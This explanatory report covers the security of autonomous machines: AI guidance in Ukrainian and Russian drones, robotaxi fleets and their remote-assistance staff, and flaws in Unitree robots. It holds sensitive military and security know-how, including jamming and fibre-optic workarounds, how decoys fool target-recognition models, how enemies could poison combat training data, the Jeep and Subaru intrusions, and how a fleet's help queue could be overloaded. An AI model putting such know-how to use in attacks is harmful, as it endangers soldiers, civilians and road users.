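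*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres and larger ones that cover wide areas. Hunder's *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems* reports that jammers used to guard only the most valuable equipment, but by 2024 were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. CSIS also cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interfered with Ukraine's own drones.

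Radios can avoid jamming by hopping between frequencies in a pattern shared by the sender and receiver. An enemy who worked out the pattern could in theory imitate the pilot, but Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, found Russian units far better at jamming whole bands than at this kind of deception. He argues that attacks on the control link haven't put Ukraine's fleet of small drones out of action. He considers the video link an acute weakness because pilots need the video to steer.

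The link can also fail without jamming. Over flat ground, an antenna at ground level has radio line of sight to a drone 100 metres up at distances of up to about 41 km. For a drone 1 metre up, the limit is about 4 km, and a hill or a row of houses shortens it further. The video also arrives two to three seconds late, according to CSIS, and in that time a lorry travelling at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres.

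### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and light pulses in the fibre carry the commands and the video. There is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot gets a clearer picture. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, Russian developers adopted fibre because Ukrainian jamming worked so well against the mostly wireless Russian drones of 2022 and 2023. The turning point came in spring 2025, when an elite Russian unit used fibre-optic drones against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Many Russian drones now use either fibre or a jam-resistant mesh radio, in which several transmitters relay one another's signals.

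Defenders have had to go back to physical methods. The Atlantic Council lists barriers, acoustic sensors, radar tripwires and, as a last resort, shotguns. It also cites reports that Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army are acquiring fibre-optic drones.

The fibre-optic cable limits the drone's range and can snag. It has also become expensive. According to the Kyiv Independent, a 50 km spool that used to cost around $300 now costs around $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. A drone with such a spool therefore costs about as much as eight radio drones. If one radio drone in eight hits its target, the fibre drone would have to hit every time to match it on cost per hit. This comparison somewhat favours radio drones, because cheap ones don't usually fly 50 km and shorter spools cost less, but it helps to explain the interest in on-board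 guidance. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module costs around $50 to $100. That adds between a seventh and two-sevenths to the cost of a $350 drone, so the module pays for itself if the hit rate rises by the same proportion, for example from 12% to 15%.

### Four functions that go by the name of AI

In news reports, "AI drones" can refer to any of four capabilities: holding a target that the pilot has chosen, navigating by camera, recognizing targets, and coordinating several drones. The evidence for these capabilities varies widely in strength.

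Holding a target, or target lock, is the least demanding task for the software. The pilot finds a lorry on the video, marks it and flips a switch. In the system that The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, one algorithm then tracks the lorry's movement while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The software only has to hold the target briefly, because a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses a 250-metre jamming radius in 9 seconds.

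Target lock is also the best documented of the four functions. By 2024 one Ukrainian company had sold over 15,000 units of target-lock software to drone makers, according to Hunder, although Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told him use was still small-scale. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it produced. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still thought neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

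By the summer of 2026, many Ukrainian drones had target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who works as an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, in an interview relayed by El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. One of them is the Hornet, whose satellite internet link can drop out in a steep dive even when nobody is jamming it. Analysts at RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describe mass use of Hornet-type drones, with a range of 30 to 200 km, against Russian supply lines. They cite 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May 2026, but this count doesn't show how often software rather than a pilot flew the final approach.

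Camera navigation replaces the satellite signal. In visual odometry, the software measures how far features on the ground shift between one frame and the next. For a camera pointing straight down from height *h*, a shift of *p* pixels means that the drone has moved about

*d* = *hp* / *f*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. At 100 metres with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 50 pixels means 5 metres. If the drone's estimate of its height is 2% too large, so is every distance, and after 60 km the error has grown to 1.2 km. Comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images corrects this drift, provided the ground has recognizable features. A snowfield or open water has few.

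An industry representative told CSIS that some of Ukraine's long-range drones match their surroundings to stored satellite and terrain data. The drones have to cross a 60 km wide belt of jammers along the border, on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Ukrainian officials refused to discuss the technology, but Zhluktenko said in 2026 that some systems could follow a route this way. So camera navigation is in use, but there are no public figures on how many drones have it or how accurate it is in combat. A drone may also still need a person for part of the flight. According to CSIS, the Lyutyi, a long-range drone known for attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route by itself, but a person mainly handled the final approach.

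Target recognition software finds objects and sorts them into types on its own. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its model on publicly available data to identify infantry, civilian cars, lorries, artillery and tanks, and says its detection range is 1 km. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces used only basic recognition and tracking. In Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, a Ukrainian air force colonel said that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drones have machine vision to recognize and follow targets, but admitted that the extent of Russia's use of AI was hard to assess. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee of the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute also says that Russia uses AI-equipped drones, and adds that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

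It is much less certain that any drone chooses its own target in combat. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says AI selects the targets in nearly every published video of long-range strikes on Russian supplies, but a strike video can't show whether a person or a program chose the target. In UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Zhluktenko, who is closer to the units, said that all the systems then in the field kept a human largely in control.

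Drones mostly can't yet coordinate with each other. In a true swarm, they would exchange information and divide up the work themselves, but in March 2025 CSIS knew only of small-scale experiments. An attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones with no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. The colonel quoted by Adevărul suspects that Russia uses AI to plan its waves of drones against Odesa. He infers this because the waves would be harder to coordinate otherwise. Such planning happens before launch and doesn't require the drones to communicate.

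### What Operation Spiderweb shows about AI

The most famous drone attack of the war is often cited as an early use of AI. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service (SSU) launched FPV drones at Russian air bases from wooden cabins that lorries had carried close to the perimeter. The SSU claims to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an independent analysis of satellite images and video, found 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged.

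According to the SSU, some drones lost their signal and switched to a planned route "using AI", and their warheads then went off automatically on contact with the target. But following a planned route doesn't require a trained model. Janes identified the control software in the released footage as ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists use, and saw pre-programmed waypoints on the screen. Its analysts think pilots probably took over by hand for the final approach.

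Other Ukrainian accounts also describe people controlling the drones. In SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the head of the service says that his best pilots gathered at a control point and that the drones had several types of communication. He doesn't mention AI. According to the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian and American officials said that live camera feeds and local mobile networks guided the drones.

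The Ukrainians reportedly trained a model on old Russian bombers in museums so that the drones would strike the bombers' weak spots. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, both attribute this only to unspecified reports. It may be true, but a hit after the signal was lost wouldn't prove it, because an autopilot can fly to the known position of a parked aircraft without recognizing anything.

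It is reasonably well established that pilots flew much of the attack over mobile networks, with an autopilot as a backup. The pilots depended on these networks, which Russia could in principle have switched off. Nobody has published evidence that a drone recognized a bomber by itself.

### How much on-board guidance helps

The published hit rates make on-board guidance look extremely effective.

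| Drones | Share that hit | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones in most units, 2024 | 30–50% | An official quoted by Hunder |
| FPV drones with new pilots, 2024 | As low as 10% | The same official |
| Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| FPV drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Several military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
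| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | The same interviewees |
| AI-operated FPV drones | Around 80% | A prediction by the official quoted by Hunder |

None of these figures comes with a count of flights. The claim that guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80% rests on consistent accounts from people CSIS interviewed, some of whom worked for companies in the industry. CSIS also says that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. Those numbers roughly follow from the same percentages, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means about 1.3, so they are not separate confirmation.

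It's also unclear which flights the figures include. A drone can crash on take-off, run out of battery or never find a target, and target lock prevents none of these. If only half the drones get far enough for the pilot to mark a target, even a perfect lock can't raise the hit rate above 50%. A rate of 70–80% therefore means either that at least 70% of the drones get that far, or that the rate includes only those that do. Units may also give scarce guided drones to their best pilots or save them for days with good visibility, which could raise the hit rate regardless of target lock.

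Operators told CSIS to expect an impact within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

On-board guidance very likely helps, because the radio link fails near the target and the drone would need to track the target by itself for only a few seconds. The size of the improvement will remain unknown until an army publishes results for guided and unguided drones flown by the same pilots against similar targets. Guidance also does not protect drones from guns and missiles. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a study by RUSI, a London defence institute, in which Ukrainian officers estimated that about 10% of strike drones reach well-defended targets in Russia.

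### Decoys, and the person who might spot them

On-board autonomy has a clear security advantage because an enemy can't jam a link that the drone no longer needs, or take control by imitating the pilot. Pilots are also harder to find when they can stop transmitting. However, an enemy can still try to deceive the drone's camera.

Both armies already use inflatable tanks, false artillery and camouflage. CSIS is inconsistent about how well these work. It lists AI's ability to detect decoys among its main findings, but also names decoys as one of the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both could be true at different times, because a model trained on one design of inflatable tank may recognize it until the enemy changes the design. CSIS says developers retrain their models frequently for this reason. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make cameras less effective, and targets in the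 dense towns of eastern Ukraine are hard to identify even with good sensors and trained operators.

A decoy tank is much easier to make than the stickers that researchers compute to fool sign-reading cameras. It looks like a tank to people as well as to software, so its maker doesn't need to know anything about the AI model. A thermal camera can help identify decoys by showing whether a vehicle's engine has run recently, but a cheap drone may not carry one.

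Another problem for software that searches for targets on its own is that most things on the ground aren't targets. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, including civilian cars, wrecks and decoys, and only 10 of them are military lorries. A model that finds 90% of the lorries and wrongly flags 2% of everything else will flag 9 lorries and about 20 other things. About two-thirds of the objects it flags are therefore not military lorries, even though its error rates look respectable.

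A pilot may notice that a tank has left no tracks or that a van is carrying a family. Pilots are unreliable too, especially when they are tired and watching grainy video, and a good decoy fools them as well. But a pilot who has doubts can circle or ask somebody else. Different pilots also make different mistakes, whereas a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every drone running the same model.

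Target lock keeps most of the benefit of human judgement, because a person decides while the picture is still good and the software takes over afterwards. The remaining risk depends on how long the drone flies alone. Not much changes in 9 seconds, but a flight from 1 km away at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds. That is long enough for a civilian car to pull alongside the target, and if the link is down, nobody can call off the attack. One expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone sent 200 km on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. A fibre-optic drone avoids this problem as long as the cable holds, because the pilot can watch until impact.

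### What a captured drone gives away

A drone that misses its target often comes down on the enemy's side of the front, where the enemy can capture it along with its software. CSIS found that an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the on-board software much harder to reproduce. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, requires a PIN before each mission, so a captor without the code can't use it.

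These precautions have limits, because a drone has to decrypt its model to use it. During an autonomous flight nobody is there to supply the key, so the key or a decrypted copy of the model must be on board. Special chips can protect a key well, but a module that costs $50 to $100 leaves little money for them. CSIS based its confidence in the encryption on interviews, many of them with manufacturers, and not on tests.

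Enemy engineers with a working module may not need to read the model, because they could show it pictures of different decoys and see which ones it accepts. The PIN makes this harder, provided they don't capture it too.

Updating models quickly may be the defenders' best protection. Ukrainian companies train small models, often with open-source software, and replace them as conditions change. If extracting the model from a captured drone takes months, the model may be out of date by then, although the decoys that fooled it might still work on its successor.

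Drones captured before launch would be more useful because they are undamaged. Russia's security service, the FSB, claims to have seized two control stations and 24 FPV drones near two airfields, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia spune că ucrainenii au folosit baloane, remorci și drone*. The FSB said the drones carried Western-made "neural control modules" that let them navigate despite jamming. Russia has been accusing Western countries of direct involvement in such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the parts' origin, and the claim needs independent confirmation.

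Either side can learn who supplies the other's army by examining captured electronics. Euromaidan Press traces Russia's fibre and mesh modems to China and describes the modems as a catalogue item. If a processor or radio is on general sale, export controls have trouble keeping it from an army, and the enemy can buy the same part and study it for weaknesses. The supplier can also stop selling. China has banned sales of key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine, according to CSIS, and similar worries about dependence have led to import bans on foreign drones elsewhere.

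### Combat footage as training data

A model needs many pictures of tanks under camouflage nets to learn to recognize them, and few countries have such pictures. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country has millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies* reports that he had earlier called this data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries.

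Ukraine's solution is to let others use its data without handing it over. In September 2026 it agreed to let up to 12 British defence companies train models on 5 million frames inside its own protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). A separate dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage (Zavadska, 2026, *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*). Russia's defence ministry says that it has built its own platform for drone developers and that more than 40 organizations have joined, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI*).

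A thief could use such a collection to train rival models, but might learn more from its gaps. If it contains hardly any pictures of a vehicle in snow, models trained on it will probably be bad at recognizing that vehicle in winter. Raw footage may also show where drones took off and which units flew them. Keeping the data in one protected system prevents a partner from losing a copy, but every company with access adds staff accounts that a spy could steal. The trained models still leave the system, and enemy engineers may eventually recover some of them from crashed drones.

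An enemy can poison the training data without breaking into any system, by placing decoys where drones will film them. If the people labelling the frames mark an inflatable tank as a real one, the next model learns to classify inflatable tanks as real. The labellers can catch the mistake if a later frame shows the tank deflating.

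## Robotaxis: fleets that depend on networks and remote staff

Robotaxis also have a radio link, but nobody normally steers them through it. The link carries ride orders, map changes, new software, and advice from staff when the driving software can't determine how to proceed. A robotaxi usually stops if it loses the link or waits too long for an answer. Many cars have stopped this way at once, so far apparently because of faults rather than attacks. An attacker who controlled the link might cause more harm. The best-known demonstration of this involved an ordinary car with a driver.

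### From the mobile network to the engine

In July 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over parts of a Jeep Cherokee from a house several miles away, while a journalist from *Wired* drove it on a motorway near St. Louis. He had agreed to the test. They turned on the wipers and the radio, then disengaged the transmission so that the accelerator had no effect.

The Jeep's entertainment system had a mobile data connection, and one of its services accepted commands from other devices on the same carrier's network without a password. This let Miller and Valasek run their own commands on the entertainment computer. That computer couldn't send messages to the engine or brakes, but it was connected to a small chip that could. The chip accepted new software without checking who had written it, so the researchers installed a modified version and used it to reach the car's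 internal network.

Most cars use an internal network called a CAN bus, which dates from the 1980s and links many small computers over shared wires. Each message carries a number that identifies its subject, such as wheel speed, but nothing that proves who sent it. Any computer on the bus can therefore imitate any other. Even so, Miller and Valasek had to spend months working out what the messages meant, and they could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse.

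Within days, Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a software fix on USB sticks. The mobile carrier also blocked the connections the attack used.

### What separates the networks in newer cars

Newer cars usually have a gateway between the parts that communicate with the outside and the parts that move the car. The gateway forwards only messages on an approved list, so an intruder in the entertainment system can't simply send a command to the brakes. Their computers also increasingly check for the maker's digital signature before installing software, a check that would have stopped the attack on the Jeep's chip.

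Some cars authenticate individual messages. The sender computes a short code from the message, a counter and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old message. A message on a classic CAN bus holds only 8 bytes of data, so the code may be just 3 bytes long. An attacker without the key has one chance in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, of guessing the code on each try. At 100 guesses a second, a correct guess would take about two days on average, and the receiver would have rejected millions of messages by then. Authentication doesn't stop an attacker who controls a computer that holds the key.

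UN Regulation 155 makes carmakers manage such risks as a condition of selling cars. The European Union has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States doesn't apply it. A maker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from suppliers, from design until the cars are off the road. For each type of vehicle, it has to assess the threats, reduce them and test the protection. After sale, it has to watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the maker's servers and abuse of access by its staff, both of which matter for robotaxis.

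ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to engineer a vehicle's cybersecurity. A team lists what an attacker could damage, works out how an attacker could reach it, and rates each attack by its impact and feasibility. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment required. The team combines the two ratings into a risk score, then decides whether to remove, reduce, transfer or accept the risk. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular gateway or type of encryption. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for finding weaknesses, but is weak evidence that a particular car has none.

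### A way in through the carmaker's website

A gateway has to let some remote commands through, because owners want to unlock or start their cars by phone. In *Hacking Subaru* (2025), Sam Curry and Shubham Shah describe how a flaw in a website for Subaru employees let them take over an employee's account. With that account they could find a customer's car from details such as a surname and postcode, unlock it, start it and see at least a year of its past locations, accurate to about 5 metres. The account covered cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report.

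In August 2025 another researcher, Eaton Zveare, described flaws in a dealers' website run by a carmaker he didn't name. The flaws let him make himself an administrator with access to over 1,000 American dealerships, and link a car to a new phone account that could unlock it.

Neither case gave control of the steering or brakes. But neither required breaking into a car, because the commands came from the maker's own servers and the cars accepted them. An intruder's power over the cars depended on what employees and dealers could do. The same is true of a robotaxi company, whose staff and servers have more influence over the car than a carmaker's do.

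### How a robotaxi service runs

When a rider orders a car, the company's dispatch system chooses one and sends it a pickup point and a destination. The car drives itself to each. If it reaches a closed road, it may request remote assistance, and the company may then change the stored map for other cars.

What an intruder could do depends on which of these systems they controlled. Through dispatch, they could send a hundred cars to the same bridge while each car still drove lawfully. With a false map, they could make cars treat open roads as closed. Control of updates would be the most serious, but the intruder would also need the company's signing key. Remote assistance falls between these in seriousness, and operators have described it in unusual detail because the US Senate asked them to.

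### What remote staff can and cannot do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its remote staff don't drive the cars or continuously watch them. They answer requests that a car sends, and the car's software can use or reject the answer. The company sent further details to Senator Edward Markey in a letter on 17 February 2026. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and more complicated ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car stays in control while it waits, and in the large majority of cases it resolves the question before a person answers. When a person does answer, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

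Waymo makes one exception to "advice only". If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February Waymo said nobody had used this outside training.

Tesla gives its staff more power. They can move the car a short distance, change its destination, lock or unlock the doors and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 mph if it is stopped or nearly stopped when they take over. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, so the limit greatly reduces the harm an impostor could do. A heavy car can still injure a pedestrian at that speed. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, allows no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to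 Request for Information*, notes that this prevents outsiders as well as staff from driving the lorries remotely.

That is a strong argument, and it applies to Waymo too, except for the 2 mph function. If the car's software has no command for remote steering, an intruder with a stolen staff password can't steer the car without first changing the software. Waymo says it also requires staff to log in with a physical security device, encrypts the connection, and limits each account to the tasks its owner is certified to do. An outside auditor has reviewed the programme, including its cybersecurity, but these are still mostly the company's own claims.

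Bad advice from remote staff can still do harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that summarises answers from seven companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on wrong information from a remote employee. All seven companies had said their cars would reject dangerous advice, but a car can do so only if its software recognises the danger. A car that asks for help because it can't interpret the scene may have little basis for overruling the answer. An impostor using a staff account could exploit this by giving false answers, but only to questions the cars sent.

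The senator's staff also object that about half of Waymo's remote employees work in the Philippines. They cite delay, because a signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way from there, compared with 150 within the United States. The extra tenth of a second matters very little when the car is driving itself and a person needs several seconds to study a picture, though it would matter a good deal to somebody steering. Their stronger objection is that foreign offices may come under different security and data laws. All seven companies withheld how often their staff intervene, which makes it harder for the public to judge how much these objections matter.

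### How long the queue can get

According to Waymo, about 70 remote employees were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is 43 cars for each of them, which works if few cars need help at the same moment. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the number of Waymos in San Francisco at about 1,000. Suppose all of them send a request at once, and each takes 30 seconds to handle. With *N* cars, *c* employees and a handling time *s*, the last car waits about

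*Ns* / *c* = 1,000 × 30 / 70 ≈ 430 seconds,

or about 7 minutes. If each request takes only 10 seconds, the figure is 2.4 minutes. But the same employees serve other cities. If only a third of them are free for San Francisco, the last car waits over 20 minutes at 30 seconds per request.

A single burst would clear fairly quickly, but in a power cut a car may get past one dark traffic light and soon reach another. Suppose it drives for a time *z* between requests. Once the staff are fully occupied, the average wait for an answer, including the handling time, is

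*w* = *Ns* / *c* − *z*.

If *z* is 2 minutes and all 70 employees are available, *w* is about 5 minutes, so each car is stopped more than two-thirds of the time. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to about 1.6 minutes. Changing the software so that cars send a request only every 8 minutes would almost eliminate the queue, even with the original 70 employees.

Companies therefore have a good reason to reduce how often cars need help. But if they then employ fewer staff per car, an event that confuses the whole fleet will produce a longer queue of requests than before. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile have fallen and that it expects staffing to change accordingly. At the February ratio, the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 employees on duty. It will probably have fewer, and how well the service copes with an emergency will depend on how quickly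 it can bring in more staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something close to this happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests caused a backlog and slow replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service in the early evening and resumed it in most areas the next day.

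Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, and in over 96% of them the car then drove on by itself. Press and city accounts have reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could stop several times, and the figure can't be right if there were about 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

Even so, Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the dispatch centre called the hotline 31 times in all. Staff or tow trucks had to fetch about 60 cars, and emergency workers moved two themselves.

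Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That seems mostly right, although the software's caution at dark traffic lights led to more requests for help than staff could handle. Axios reports that mobile networks also failed, which may have kept some requests from reaching them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard when the system treats each car separately.

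Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, and says it can bring in more staff in an emergency. From July 2026, a California law required operators to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. But DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, mentioned traffic jams on 4 July as a further cause of public concern. Later that month, Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reported a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews.

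An attacker could reproduce some of these conditions. Sabotaging a substation would stall robotaxis as a side effect, even if the attacker knew nothing about them. An attacker targeting the robotaxis themselves would look for an easy way to confuse many cars at once, since aiming a laser at a LiDAR affects too few cars to fill the queue for remote staff.

### Cones, fires and a stopped fleet

The power cut is one of several recorded disruptions, and they have very different causes.

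| Place and date | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise robotaxis stopped unexpectedly in traffic | Fault |
| San Francisco, summer 2023 | Activists put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis | Protest |
| Los Angeles, June 2025 | People burned at least five Waymos during demonstrations | Attack, during a protest |
| San Francisco, 2025 | About 50 people ordered Waymos to one dead-end street | Prank |
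| San Francisco, December 2025 | Waymos waited for remote staff during a power cut | Fault |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | At least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped | Fault, according to police |

The cones worked because a robotaxi is supposed to stop when an unexplained object is directly in front of its sensors. The car then stayed there until somebody removed the cone. The activist group Safe Street Rebel, which objected to plans for more robotaxis in the city, published videos of the method. It cost them nothing and didn't damage the car. A company could train its software to recognise a cone on the bonnet, but a car that drove off with an unknown object on it would be less safe.

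The fires in Los Angeles happened on 8 June 2025, during demonstrations against immigration raids, and Waymo stopped serving the area. A crowd in San Francisco had already burned a Waymo in February 2024. A human taxi driver might have turned round on seeing a crowd, but a robotaxi surrounded by people stays still to avoid hitting anyone. City authorities or the company can warn the cars to avoid an area, but they have to do so before the crowd arrives. At the San Francisco hearing on the power cut, Waymo wouldn't commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" alerts.

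The organizer of the dead-end prank jokingly compared it to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with requests. The cars arrived, waited and left, and the riders paid a small no-show fee. In September 2022 someone maliciously did much the same to Yandex Taxi in Moscow, causing a queue of human drivers at one address. A company can limit the number of cars it sends to one street, which is probably enough against 50 people with real accounts, but an intruder in the dispatch system could bypass the limit.

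Cars run by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, were already stopping unexpectedly by 2023. In the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), officials complained that Cruise didn't disclose how long the stops lasted. City records showed that the stops lasted from minutes to hours.

The largest stoppage in China began around 9 pm on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan. Baidu's robotaxis halted in the road, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes it as the first mass shutdown reported in the country. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to get out. According to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, local media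 reported that some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars. Police reported no injuries.

The police blamed a system malfunction but gave no details. According to a July 2026 column on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, and several other vehicles then ran into the back of stopped ones. One passenger also said that customer service had told him of a network fault. A lost connection would explain why a hundred cars stopped at the same time, but a bad update or a failed server could have had the same effect. In September FintecDaily, a Chinese finance site, reported that Baidu had restarted the service in some outer districts but still hadn't published the cause.

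If the column is right, Wuhan had a different problem from San Francisco, where most of the cars were waiting for people who had too much to do. The Wuhan cars were apparently set to stop wherever they were when they lost contact. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without remote assistance until they find a suitable place to pull over. China has drafted a mandatory standard that would similarly require a car to handle a lost connection itself, without relying on remote staff. Pulling over in this way would also make jamming or an attack on the operator's servers less useful, because the cars would clear the road before stopping.

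As of October 2026, there is no publicly known case of anyone maliciously taking over the driving of a robotaxi. This is moderately good evidence that such attacks are rare, since people would see a hijacked car on a city street and probably post a video within minutes. It is weaker evidence that quieter intrusions are rare, because bystanders can't tell whether a fleet was stopped by an intruder or lost access to its server, and only the operator has the logs. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars. Waymo treated its answer to that question as confidential.

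### The recordings as a second prize

Even a thief who can't move the cars may want their camera recordings. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At an average of 20 mph, that is more than 200,000 hours on the street, with cameras facing in every direction. The cars don't send all of this footage to the company. They also have cabin cameras, which staff can use to check whether a car is empty or clean.

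Police already use robotaxi footage. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that investigators in San Francisco and Arizona had obtained search warrants for it, and in 2025 the Los Angeles police published a Waymo recording in an appeal for information about a hit-and-run driver. Requesting this footage is much like asking a shop for its security video, except that a robotaxi may have filmed a street with no fixed camera. Waymo says it hands over data only in response to a valid legal request, such as a warrant or court order, and challenges requests that are too broad. Even with this policy, a court can order the company to produce any data it has kept.

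The amount of data that operators keep matters for security as well as privacy, because an attacker with a stolen password can get it without a warrant. The Subaru flaw exposed a year of location history largely because the company had stored that much. Governments also worry about recordings held by foreign carmakers.

Recordings can also leak through remote assistance, because staff see live video. To limit this, Motional lets staff see the outside cameras but not the cabin, and Waymo bans personal phones on the operations floor. Aurora records its remote sessions for later review, which helps investigators but leaves more for an intruder to find. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says it doesn't keep the raw data it streams to staff once a session ends, although it does record their screens for training.

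## Unitree's robots: software flaws in machines that move

Most walking robots belong to customers, who set them up with a phone app and may never install an update, whereas a robotaxi company runs its own cars and can take a faulty one off the road. Unitree, founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2016, makes some of the most affordable walking robots. It sells four-legged robots, including the Go1, Go2 and B2, and humanoids, including the G1, H1 and R1. Between spring 2025 and August 2026, researchers published five sets of findings about these robots. Most of the flaws involved a robot or a Unitree server acting on a message without properly checking who had sent it.

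### How a message becomes a movement

A legged robot runs many programs at once. One works out the body's posture from motion and joint sensors, another decides where to put the feet, and others handle the cameras, voice commands and updates. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that a master program on Unitree's G1 supervises 26 such services.

Many robots exchange data through ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software. A program publishes messages, such as joint angles, on a named topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them. ROS 2 usually delivers the messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. When a new program starts, it announces itself on the local network, and DDS connects it to the programs that use the same topics. An engineer can therefore plug in a laptop and watch the joint angles within seconds.

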